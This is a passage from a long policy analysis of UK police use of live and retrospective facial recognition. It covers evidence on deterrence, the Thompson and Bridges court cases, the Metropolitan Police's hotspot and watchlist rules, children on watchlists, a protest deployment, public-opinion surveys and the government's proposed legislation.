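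The Danish study also had to separate two effects of a DNA database, which should reduce the number of crimes that offenders commit and raise the share that police solve. The number of solved crimes is the product of the two, so conviction figures understate the deterrent effect. If registration makes police 5% more likely to solve a crime, and people commit 10% fewer crimes as a result, the number of solved crimes falls by only 5.5% (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945). After allowing for this, Anker and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%.

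That estimate is the best evidence available that live facial recognition could reduce crime. If it applied to Croydon, a rise of about 5% in offenders' chance of being caught would produce the whole 10.5% fall. Across London, where the vans account for about 1% of arrests, it would imply a fall in crime of about 2%, or thousands fewer offences a year. A study the size of the one in Essex could easily miss a fall that small.

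But a DNA database deters offenders differently from a van. Somebody whose DNA is on file knows that a trace left at any future crime could identify them. A van can identify only people who are already on a watchlist, many of whom police have already linked to an offence, so it gives them more reason to avoid the high street than to avoid committing another crime. The 2% figure is also probably too high, because counting every van arrest as an increase in detection assumes that police would not otherwise have found any of these people.

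Retrospective search is much closer to the DNA database. A person whose custody photograph is on the Police National Database can be identified from any camera that films them committing a crime, just as a person on the DNA database can be identified from any trace they leave. If DNA registration deters people, a searchable photograph may do so too. There seems to be no comparable research on facial recognition. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, published in October 2026, notes that recent reviews find only limited evidence on how effective the technology is in police work.

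### Where the claim is most plausible

The best argument for the government's claim is that many crimes are caught on camera. Most shoplifters and street robbers leave no usable DNA, but a shop camera, phone or video doorbell may well film them. Police can use retrospective search to identify some of them within minutes, then use live cameras to help find those who do not answer the door. No earlier technology has made faces searchable on this scale. If even a modest share of 300,000 searches a year identifies an offender whom police would not otherwise have found, facial recognition could reasonably rank above most of what police have adopted since the 1980s.

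That argument depends mainly on searches of stored images. The vans help police more quickly find people they have already identified, which is useful but much less like using DNA. The comparison is therefore a better argument for the white paper's national facial recognition system than for its 40 vans. The Home Office could test the comparison by publishing how many retrospective searches lead to a charge.

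## Wrongful stops and the court rulings

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's rewritten policy on its use. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, after a false alert. The judges ruled only on the wording of the policy, so no court has decided whether his stop was lawful.

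### The stop near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 Thompson, a Black Londoner, was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people away from violence. As he passed police cameras near London Bridge station, the facial recognition system wrongly matched his face with a picture of his brother. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

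Officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* adds that they repeatedly demanded fingerprints, checked him for scars and tattoos, and kept him for over 20 minutes. The group's earlier *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says almost 30 minutes. Big Brother Watch supported his case, and the judges gave no figure for how long he was held.

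The officers let Thompson go after checking his brother's record on the Police National Computer, the national records system. The judges say a passport photograph on Thompson's phone confirmed his identity. In Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, Thompson says his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police". Both accounts could be true if officers accepted the passport only after checking the brother's record.

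In December 2024 the force agreed to pay Thompson an undisclosed sum, and he withdrew the part of his claim that concerned the stop.

The force's threshold that day was 0.60, and it rose to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. The judges mention that the two faces were very similar but do not give the score, so it is unclear whether today's threshold would have prevented the alert. Brothers can look alike enough to pass a strict threshold and to mislead an officer.

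### What the totals leave out

Other mistaken stops are less well documented. Researchers counted 14 in the last six London trials, and police misidentified at least seven people at rugby matches in Cardiff in early 2018. The Metropolitan Police told the High Court that there were 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025. Officers had no contact with four of the people flagged, so they apparently approached the other eight.

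In totals like these, Thompson's stop counts as one false alert and no arrest, the same as a stop that ends after a few words. His case shows a weakness in the officer's check that the totals do not capture. The officers noticed that something was wrong, but they asked more questions instead of ending the stop, and Thompson had to prove that he was somebody else. The force's statement that no false alert has ever led to an arrest is true of his case too, although officers threatened to arrest him.

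One case cannot show how often this happens. Thompson's stop was probably unusually long, because in the year to September 2025 the force's officers spoke to each wrongly flagged person for less than five minutes. To judge the officer's check, outsiders would need a record of how long each mistaken stop lasted, what officers demanded, and whether they had doubts from the start.

Some stops near the cameras follow no alert, so they would not appear in any count of false alerts. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch and the other claimant, described one in a witness statement. She said that near London Bridge in February 2024 an officer tried to stop a passer-by with a covered face and called the covering "suspicious activity". The judges did not find the statement untrue, but they refused to admit it because it concerned how police apply the policy, which was not part of the claim.

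Errors in retrospective searches are a separate problem and can lead to an arrest far from any camera. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. The inspectors did not examine live facial recognition, so their findings are not evidence about the vans.

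### The South Wales ruling of 2020

Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at an anti-arms protest there, according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). He was not on a watchlist and officers did not stop him, so his case concerned what police may do to any passer-by.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. The High Court accepted in 2019 that scanning a face is an interference, even when the software deletes the template almost at once, because a template identifies one person in a way that an ordinary photograph does not. It still ruled for the police, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision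 on 11 August 2020. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

South Wales Police lost on three points, the most important being that its policies left officers too much discretion. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone, and none of the force's documents set criteria for where the cameras could go. The judges did not fault objective categories, such as people wanted on a warrant.

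The second failure was in the force's data protection impact assessment, the document that sets out the risks of using personal data and how to reduce them. The force wrote it assuming that scanning did not infringe Article 8, so it did not properly assess the risk to people's privacy.

The third failure was a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force breached it because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The later National Physical Laboratory study helped forces check for such bias.

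Bridges lost on proportionality, meaning whether the benefit justified the intrusion. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible and said it did not carry more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people. In court, that reasoning weakens the critics' most common argument, which rests on the millions of faces scanned. It is a sensible way to decide one man's claim, but Parliament makes rules for everybody and can reasonably add the small intrusions together.

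### How the Metropolitan Police rewrote its rules

The judges in the 2020 case declined to draft new rules for the police. South Wales Police revised its own documents, and the College of Policing issued its national guidance.

The Metropolitan Police decided on 14 March 2024, three weeks after the Thompson stop, to review its facial recognition policy, and replaced it on 11 September. Big Brother Watch credits its legal action for the change. Thompson and Carlo issued their claim on 24 May, after the force had decided on the review, but the claim may still have affected the new policy. In June the force accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended.

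The new policy narrowed the watchlist categories for "victims" and people at "risk of harm". The campaigners also say that it removed these categories, but the force can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if it has specific intelligence about where they will be.

| Reason for deployment | Who can be on the watchlist | Where the cameras can go |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | Suspects sought by the local command for offence types common there; suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders under joint supervision by police and other agencies | In the hotspot, or on routes into it within about 300 metres |
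| Missing-person hotspot | All missing people the force is seeking | As above |
| Protecting an event or critical infrastructure | People with terrorism convictions; suspects who threaten public safety; people wanted by the courts; people under certain orders or restrictions | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access points |
| Specific intelligence about a person | Suspects in serious crimes; people wanted by the courts; supervised offenders; missing or vulnerable people; victims of serious crime | Where the intelligence places the person |

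The authorising officer must check that a deployment is proportionate, whatever the reason for it. Under the force's policy, a deployment should be harder to justify the more people it affects, which is a stricter test than the Court of Appeal applied in the Bridges case.

To find hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjust for the scores of neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if it scores in the top quarter for its part of London, so even parts with little crime have hotspots.

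The written definition is looser than that method suggests. An area qualifies as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter for either its crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising. If the two rates were unrelated, about 44% of areas would qualify (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). The force says hotspots cover 25% of London. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated 47%.

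Utley counted the routes into hotspots and calculated that police could choose from 85% of London, or 62% if he considered only roads. The force answered that the true figure was 7.6%, which is the share of London's total area that is both in a hotspot and suitable for cameras, excluding the access routes. That total area includes gardens, buildings and the Thames, where no van could park. A fairer measure would be the share of suitable places that are in a hotspot, which is probably nearer a quarter.

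### What the High Court decided in 2026

Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy breached Article 8, and also Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly. They accepted that police have the power to use the technology, and that the policy was public and understandable. The outcome therefore depended on foreseeability, meaning whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

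A policy can give officers wide discretion and still pass this test, unless the decision depends in practice on the will of the person making it. For example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 against British stop and search powers that an officer could use on a hunch. The UK Supreme Court later upheld a different search power because officers needed recorded grounds and could use it only in a defined area for a limited time.

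On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the whole claim. The judges found that the rules on why, who and where worked together, with proportionality as a further limit on every deployment. The claimants had objected that police could designate a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges took that phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, applied to a specific test, not one officer's instinct. They also rejected the suggestion that police could choose any crowded place. Tower Bridge and Tate Modern, for instance, are busy but are not hotspots.

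The judges dismissed Utley's percentages as "unenlightening", since a policy covering most of London could be lawful and one covering very little could be arbitrary. They were right about foreseeability, but the size of the area matters much more to whether the policy is proportionate, which the claimants had not asked the court to decide.

The judges' reasoning is less convincing where it relies on a link between the people on a list and the place where police use it. That link is strongest for suspects sought by the local command, but the force's lawyer accepted that several other categories have none. London's lists also barely differ in length from one place to the next, so either the unlinked categories make up most of each list or the force does little to adapt its lists to the place.

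The judges also wrote that adding names with no local connection caused "no more or less intrusion" on innocent people. That is true of the scan itself, but test results quoted elsewhere in the judgment show that a longer watchlist produces more false alerts. The extra risk is probably small at the force's current threshold.

### Questions left open

The claimants did not argue that the policy or any deployment was disproportionate, or bring a claim under the equality duty. Their lawyer suggested that police might use the cameras more in areas with large ethnic minority communities, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. The judges declined to rule on permanent cameras such as Croydon's, on whether the force reuses watchlists, or on whether large watchlists are effective policing.

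The judges upheld the Metropolitan Police's written policy against one kind of challenge. After the ruling, the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, described the result more broadly, saying the court had been clear that "our use of live facial recognition is lawful". William Page, of Birmingham Law School, writes on Inforrm that the policy's legality still rests on an incomplete legal analysis.

Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study the use of algorithms in policing, suggest that the judges may have been hinting that someone should make the missing arguments properly. Discrimination looks the more promising of these, because the Court of Appeal has already called the effect of a scan on an ordinary passer-by negligible. The High Court accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful. But a claimant would need good evidence, and Oswald and colleagues point out that police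 routinely delete watchlists after use, so outsiders cannot check who was on them.

They also cite figures from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality body, which intervened in the case. Over 130 London deployments, the average watchlist had 15,537 faces, and an average of about nine people were correctly identified per deployment, or 0.06% of the list. That percentage is a poor measure of effectiveness, because most people on the list would not be expected to pass the cameras during a single deployment.

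Thompson said in April that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case. As of mid-May, he still intended to appeal, according to Inforrm. By early December, there appeared to be no public report that a court had granted or refused permission, or heard the appeal.

### What the rulings mean for forces with new vans

The Court of Appeal accepted in 2020 that local policies can provide an adequate legal framework, so a force does not need a national law or policy before it uses a van. But each force's own policy must be adequate, and the High Court examined only London's. The 2020 requirements still apply to every force because a High Court ruling cannot overturn one from the Court of Appeal.

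A force that copies London's rules closely can rely on the 2026 ruling with some confidence, but it is more open to legal challenge if it lists broader categories of people. For example, national guidance allows forces to list witnesses and close associates of wanted people in exceptional cases, but neither group appears in the London categories that the court upheld. A force that borrows a van also needs its own rules and assessments, because the equality duty applies to every force that uses the technology.

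Copying the hotspot rule outside London could cause problems. In a quiet rural area, a place could be in the top quarter for crime with very few crimes, so using a van there might meet the definition of a hotspot and still be disproportionate.

Malcolm Dowden, a privacy expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Computer Weekly that the ruling was likely to increase use of the technology in policing and perhaps at the border. Legislation could replace many of the police forces' local rules, but until then, a force's own policy is its main protection against a legal challenge like the one Bridges brought.

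### Children on watchlists

The placing of children on watchlists shows how much a clear rule can leave to an officer's judgment. Wilding and Dathan, in *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12*, asked six forces how many under-18s had been on their watchlists, and four gave figures.

| Force | Times under-18s appeared | Deployments covered | Force's stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
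| Metropolitan Police | About 945 (average of 105) | Nine, over three years | An authorising officer must approve; none under 13 so far |
| South Wales | 632 | All since 2022 | Only where there is significant risk |
| Bedfordshire | 22 | Four in 2025 | Only the most serious arrestable offences; none under 13 |
| Hampshire | 8 | Four | No age limit given |

The total of about 1,600 counts children's appearances on watchlists, so a child on several lists is counted more than once. It is also far from complete. If the nine London deployments were typical, the lists for the force's 203 deployments in the year to September 2025 would have included about 21,000 such appearances. Six of the children on South Wales lists were under 13, an age group for which the software is less reliable.

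No force gave a breakdown of its reasons for listing children. Finding a missing 13-year-old at risk of exploitation is one of the best cases for using a van, and a much stronger one than finding a 13-year-old suspected of shoplifting. Hampshire police said that under-18s make up a significant proportion of the high-risk missing people reported to them. Dame Rachel de Souza, the children's commissioner for England, was "deeply concerned" and questioned why police needed to list children at all.

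The 2026 ruling offers little help here because the claimants did not challenge the separate guidance on children in London's policy. The main categories for a crime hotspot depend on the suspected offence or court order, so a child suspected of theft can meet the same test as an adult. Protecting children then depends on the officer who approves the list, who would need to take care each time to consider 105 children individually on a list of many thousands. Publishing how many of the children were missing and how many were suspects would show whether officers are reserving this power for serious cases.

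### Cameras at a protest

On 16 May 2026, less than a month after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time. The cameras in Cardiff had scanned Bridges at a protest years earlier, although Statewatch describes the Metropolitan Police operation as the first police use at any protest.

The previous September, the force had not used the cameras at a Unite the Kingdom march of more than 110,000 people. Rowley saw no "intelligence basis" for doing so, according to Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*. The force had used them at the Notting Hill Carnival only weeks before, so it had to deny accusations of double standards, Jaffer reported in *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*.

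In a statement quoted by LADbible, the force said it expected significant numbers at the May march and had intelligence about the event. This closely follows the policy's test for events, which requires both an expected crowd and intelligence that a threat to public safety is likely. The cameras were for people suspected of posing such a threat in connection with Unite the Kingdom, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time*. The force announced no similar plan for the pro-Palestinian march held the same day.

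Officers set up the cameras at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras stations, where marchers were likely to arrive, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026). The policy allows cameras near the closest transport access points to an event. Whether that includes main-line stations serving people from across the country depends on how broadly the policy is read. Many of the people scanned there must have been ordinary travellers.

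The cameras led to three arrests, all of people wanted for failing to appear in court and none linked to either protest (Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*). Police also arrested men wanted over an incident in Birmingham in which a car ran somebody over, but apparently found them without the cameras. The policy allows event watchlists to include people wanted by the courts, so the three arrests were within the rules. They do little to support the stated reason for the deployment, though the cameras might have kept dangerous people away.

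The main objection to using the cameras at protests is that they may deter people from attending. Carlo told the High Court that she had decided not to join a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after police announced that they would use the cameras there. She campaigns against the technology, so her reaction may not be typical, but even a small deterrent effect on lawful protest matters. Jasleen Chaggar calls the May deployment "alarmingly" Orwellian in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that the technology can help tackle crime, but wants police to meet a higher standard of justification for using it at protests.

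London's policy already tells officers to consider this deterrent effect, which was one reason the High Court found the policy lawful. But according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not challenge the use of cameras at major public events as such. Someone scanned at King's Cross that day would therefore have to bring a new case to find out whether the deployment was proportionate.

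## Public opinion, the consultation and the proposed law

About two in three people in England and Wales support police use of facial recognition, but only 36% think live cameras are usually or always acceptable in low-crime areas. On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law that would limit where police can use the technology, require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog. The government does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, so the vans still operate under general laws and local police policies.

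### The Home Office survey

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports an online survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Researchers drew the sample at random from a panel recruited by address, which makes the survey more reliable than a poll of volunteers. Forty percent of those invited took part, and the margin of error for the whole sample is about two percentage points.

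Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition, 11% opposed it, and about a quarter took neither side or did not know. Most of the support was mild, with 49% tending to support it and 14% strongly supporting it.

Support depended heavily on trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted the police completely. Among those who did not trust them at all, 30% were in support and 39% were opposed.

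People aged 55 and over and White people were more likely than others to support the technology. People aged 16 to 34 and Black people were more likely to oppose it, and Asian people were more likely to say that police should never use live cameras to look for suspects. Only 207 respondents were Black, so any percentage for them has a margin of error of about seven points or more. The survey is therefore better evidence that these differences exist than of their size. The Home Office also warns that something other than age or ethnicity may explain the differences.

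From a list of concerns, 68% of respondents picked misuse or hacking, 49% false identification and 20% bias. People might answer differently now, because the fieldwork took place in January 2025, seven months before the Home Office announced its first ten vans and almost a year before it published the test showing bias in the software for searching stored images. At the time, only a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of the technology.

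Two-thirds of respondents said live cameras would not affect whether they entered an area. Another 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away. Big Brother Watch's *Mass expansion of facial recognition will "perpetuate existing biases"* (2025) cites this as evidence of widespread scepticism among minority groups. The survey supports the comparison, but a higher likelihood of avoiding the cameras does not mean that most people in those groups would do so. People may also act differently from how they say they would when they need to go shopping.

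### How the question changes the answer

The same respondents gave very different levels of approval depending on the question.

| Subject of the question | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition in general | Support | 64% |
| A van looking for suspects | At least sometimes acceptable | 88% |
| A van looking for suspects | Always or usually acceptable | 59% |
| A van looking for vulnerable people | Always or usually acceptable | 65% |
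| Live cameras in a high-crime area | Always or usually acceptable | 79% |
| Live cameras in a low-crime area | Always or usually acceptable | 36% |

The 88% includes the 29% of respondents who found a van only "sometimes" acceptable. Someone who would allow a van after a terrorist attack but not on an ordinary Saturday could have given that answer. The remaining 59% is a better measure of support for routine use.

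Opposition depended just as much on how the question was worded. Of the 306 people who said police should never use live cameras to find suspects, 54% accepted them for murder when asked about particular offences, and only 30% still rejected them for every offence.

Acceptance also varied by place: 81% of respondents accepted the cameras at airports, 64% at protests, 61% in shopping centres and high streets, and 37% in residential streets. Respondents were about as willing to accept them at protests, which campaigners treat as particularly sensitive, as on the high street, where most vans go.

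Even parts of London with little crime have police "hotspots", and many people who approve of cameras in high-crime areas might object to one there. The high-crime figure therefore does not directly measure support for cameras in hotspots.

The description of the van may also have affected the answers. It included the reassuring detail that an officer reviews each match before approaching anyone. It called the person on the watchlist a "suspect" and did not mention that lists can include witnesses, or that the software sometimes flags the wrong person. But it also left out the immediate deletion of most face templates, and mentioning this might have raised support.

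In the foreword to the consultation, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, wrote that the public supports the technology "if it is used with the necessary safeguards". The survey's general question did not mention safeguards, so the 64% figure does not measure how much support depends on them. Researchers could test this by describing the safeguards to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

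In a smaller survey of 1,001 people in January 2026, almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it, according to Policing Insight. This suggests that people can approve of the technology without trusting its users. Rules and outside checks could plausibly narrow the gap between approval and trust, but more accurate software might not.

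### A consultation overtaken by the vans

The Home Office consulted from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It argued that a new law was needed because Parliament wrote its detailed rules for taking and keeping DNA and fingerprints before computers could match faces quickly and accurately. The rules on facial images give police more discretion, and no specific statutory body oversees them.

In its consultation, the Home Office asked which technologies and organisations a new law should cover, when police should be able to use the technologies, and who should authorise and who should oversee their use. It chose not to ask separately about live cameras, searches of stored images and phone checks, so the answers are a poor guide to what people think of the vans.

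Mahmood announced the 40 vans with 17 days of the consultation left. Liberty objected that this undermined public trust. The objection is stronger because the Home Office announced this five-fold increase in the vans it funds seven weeks after concluding, in the consultation document, that existing law did not give police enough confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". The document also concluded that the law did not consistently give the public confidence that police would use the technology responsibly.

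Ministers can reasonably defend ordering the vans early on the grounds that they take time to buy, but this is a weaker defence for using them before the new rules exist.

The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks of the closing date but took almost 38. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That caution is right, because people with strong views are the most likely to respond. The ministry was less careful in its news release, where it said the consultation "highlights" strong support for the technology. The random survey is much better evidence of that support.

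The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, reports public support for a specific law but differing views on what it should contain.

### Who wants what

Ministers want a law that lets police use the technology more, with clearer limits. Jones said that people "by and large" support it but want more assurance about safety and privacy, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. She said she would not expect police to use it for an unpaid parking fine, for example. That example rules out very little, since most parking fines are civil penalties that would not put anyone on a police watchlist.

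Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, and Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, welcomed the promise of a clearer framework. Neil Basu, the former head of counter-terrorism policing, said the technology had had "a difficult start" and called the consultation "absolutely necessary". The Home Office published all three comments in its own announcement, so they are not a cross-section of police opinion. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, also supports consistent regulation, which would give its members a more predictable market.

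Opinion in Parliament only partly follows party lines. The Conservatives support the expansion, and in 2023 their policing minister, Chris Philp, pressed forces to use facial recognition more. But David Davis, a former Conservative cabinet minister, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, were among 65 MPs and peers who called that October for an immediate stop to live facial recognition. The Liberal Democrats have since questioned the government about bias.

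Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the most developed alternative from campaigners. Liberty wants Britain to adopt the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes. These include finding missing people and the victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. Under the Act, a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused.

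Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) welcomed the consultation as "especially urgent", because police forces and private companies had already adopted facial recognition without specific legislation. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wants a law that covers any technology used to identify, monitor or profile people for law enforcement, and that also applies to bodies such as councils and the tax authority. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

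Some academics prefer flexible regulation to tight limits. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposes an Act containing the general rules and main safeguards, with secondary legislation for the details of each use. Ministers can change secondary legislation faster than an Act, which helps the rules keep up with the technology, but Parliament usually scrutinises it less closely. Gikay would require independent approval only for specified deployments.

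The data protection regulator, the ICO, also supports more specific law. It warned that a new watchdog might interpret the rules differently from existing regulators, and asked for a legal duty to consult and formal agreements on working together (ICO, 2026). Police forces could otherwise get conflicting instructions about the same van.

### What the government proposed in November

The new law would make clear that police use of facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", and so limited to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present. London's vans averaged nearly ten alerts per deployment in 2026, so officers could truthfully say that almost any busy street meets this test.

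As worded in the announcement, the test may be looser than current guidance, which requires officers to record their grounds for expecting people on the watchlist to be at the location. The test's effect will depend on whether a crime hotspot counts as intelligence, because the Metropolitan Police gives hotspots as the reason for nearly all its deployments. The law would change little if crime figures were enough, but it would stop most of London's current deployments if it required a tip about a person's movements.

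The test also covers only "wanted people". Read literally, it would rule out sending a van solely to find a missing child, a use the public finds more acceptable than looking for suspects. The government presumably does not intend this, but the bill will need to allow for such searches. The announcement also contains no proposed limits on who can be on a watchlist, although the consultation gave this as an example of where the law should restrict police discretion.

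The government would require rigorous, independent testing for discrimination by age, gender or race. The announcement gives no pass mark. The same software can meet the National Physical Laboratory's fairness standard with a short watchlist and fail it with a long one. A rule that only required a test would probably make no difference to the Home Office's vans, because the laboratory tested their algorithm in 2022. A stronger rule would require testing at the match threshold and watchlist length that a force uses, and a new test when either changes substantially.

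A statutory code of practice would set standards that all forces "must abide by". This sounds stronger than the existing Surveillance Camera Code, which police only have to take into account. Ministers would write the new code in consultation with the watchdog, so the watchdog would not have the final say on the rules it enforces.

The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, advise on standards and check compliance. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. An injunction would be a real sanction, but a slow one for a deployment that lasts an afternoon. The ICO already has a similar power, since it can order a police force to stop processing personal data unlawfully. The watchdog's main advantage may be that it would specialise in this technology and could inspect forces regularly.

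In the consultation, the government proposed a law only for law enforcement. In its response, it extended the proposal to other public bodies and promised a separate code for businesses, including shops. It also plans for the law to cover similar technologies, as JUSTICE had asked.

The new law would give police and other authorised users specific powers as well as duties. According to the response, the framework should support the adoption of new surveillance technologies, so police forces might find deployments easier to defend in court after the law passes.

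### How far the proposals meet the critics' demands

| Demand | What the November announcement offers |
|---|---|
| Independent approval before a deployment | None mentioned; the watchdog could seek an injunction in extreme cases |
| Live use only for serious crime and a few other purposes | A proportionality test, with no list of offences |
| A halt until Parliament legislates | None; the number of vans is due to triple |
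| Independent testing for bias | Yes, but no pass mark |
| A watchdog with enforcement powers | Yes, through the courts |
| A law that covers other technologies and public bodies | Largely accepted |

The most important gap in the proposals is the lack of independent approval before a deployment. At present a senior officer approves the force's own deployment, and under the proposals an outsider might intervene only after something had gone wrong. The main objections to prior approval are delay and cost. If 60 vans each went out once a week, an independent authority would receive 60 requests a week, or about 3,100 a year, which a small team could probably handle. Forces often plan deployments days or weeks ahead, and Liberty's 24-hour rule would deal with emergencies. The case against prior approval therefore looks weak, unless the approvals became a formality.

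Limiting live facial recognition to serious crime is harder to judge. Supporters argue that only serious harm can justify scanning thousands of innocent people. Once police have sent out a van to look for a murder suspect, adding a shoplifter to the watchlist barely increases the intrusion on everyone else, but minor offences could become a reason to send vans out more often. The public does not clearly favour a strict limit. Most people in the Home Office survey accepted live facial recognition even for antisocial behaviour and fraud, though approval was highest for terrorism, murder and sexual violence.

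A halt would give Parliament time to set the rules before use grows, but it would also prevent some arrests. A compromise, which the announcement does not include, would be to let existing vans continue and hold back the new ones until the law is in force.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies but cannot force police to comply. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, published in February, Webster (2026) called the new law a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". He also welcomed the November plan, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) he listed seven questions that it left open, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the Act and which only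 in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He raised these doubts as a supporter of the government's direction. He had also seen differences in practice between forces at recent deployments, which is a good argument for national rules.

### The rules until the bill passes

The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce it in Parliament, and there was no sign by early December that they had.

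The detailed rules will probably arrive last, because both Houses must pass the bill and the government must set up the watchdog before ministers can consult it on the code. The new vans could be in use well before that process ends. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee will separately examine whether new police technologies are delivering the intended benefits. Their *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, also mentions concerns about bias in facial recognition.

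Until the new law takes effect, police will continue to rely on their common law powers, within these limits:

| Existing rule | What it requires of a force using a van | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Any interference with privacy, expression or assembly must be lawful, necessary and proportionate | The courts, if somebody affected brings a case |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | The use of biometric data must be strictly necessary, and the force must assess the risks | The ICO and the courts |
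| Equality Act 2010 | The force must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination | The courts and the Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Surveillance Camera Code, under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | The force must take the code into account | Courts can consider a breach, but the Commissioner cannot penalise it |
| College of Policing guidance and the force's own policy | Officers should follow them or have a good reason not to | Senior officers, and the courts in some cases |

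These rules are binding, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police in breach of three of them. But each force writes its own policy, and it usually takes a regulator's audit or a citizen's lawsuit to establish whether that policy is good enough. Two towns with identical vans can therefore have different thresholds, watchlist categories and rules on children. This will also apply to the new vans unless the proposed law and its code come into force first.
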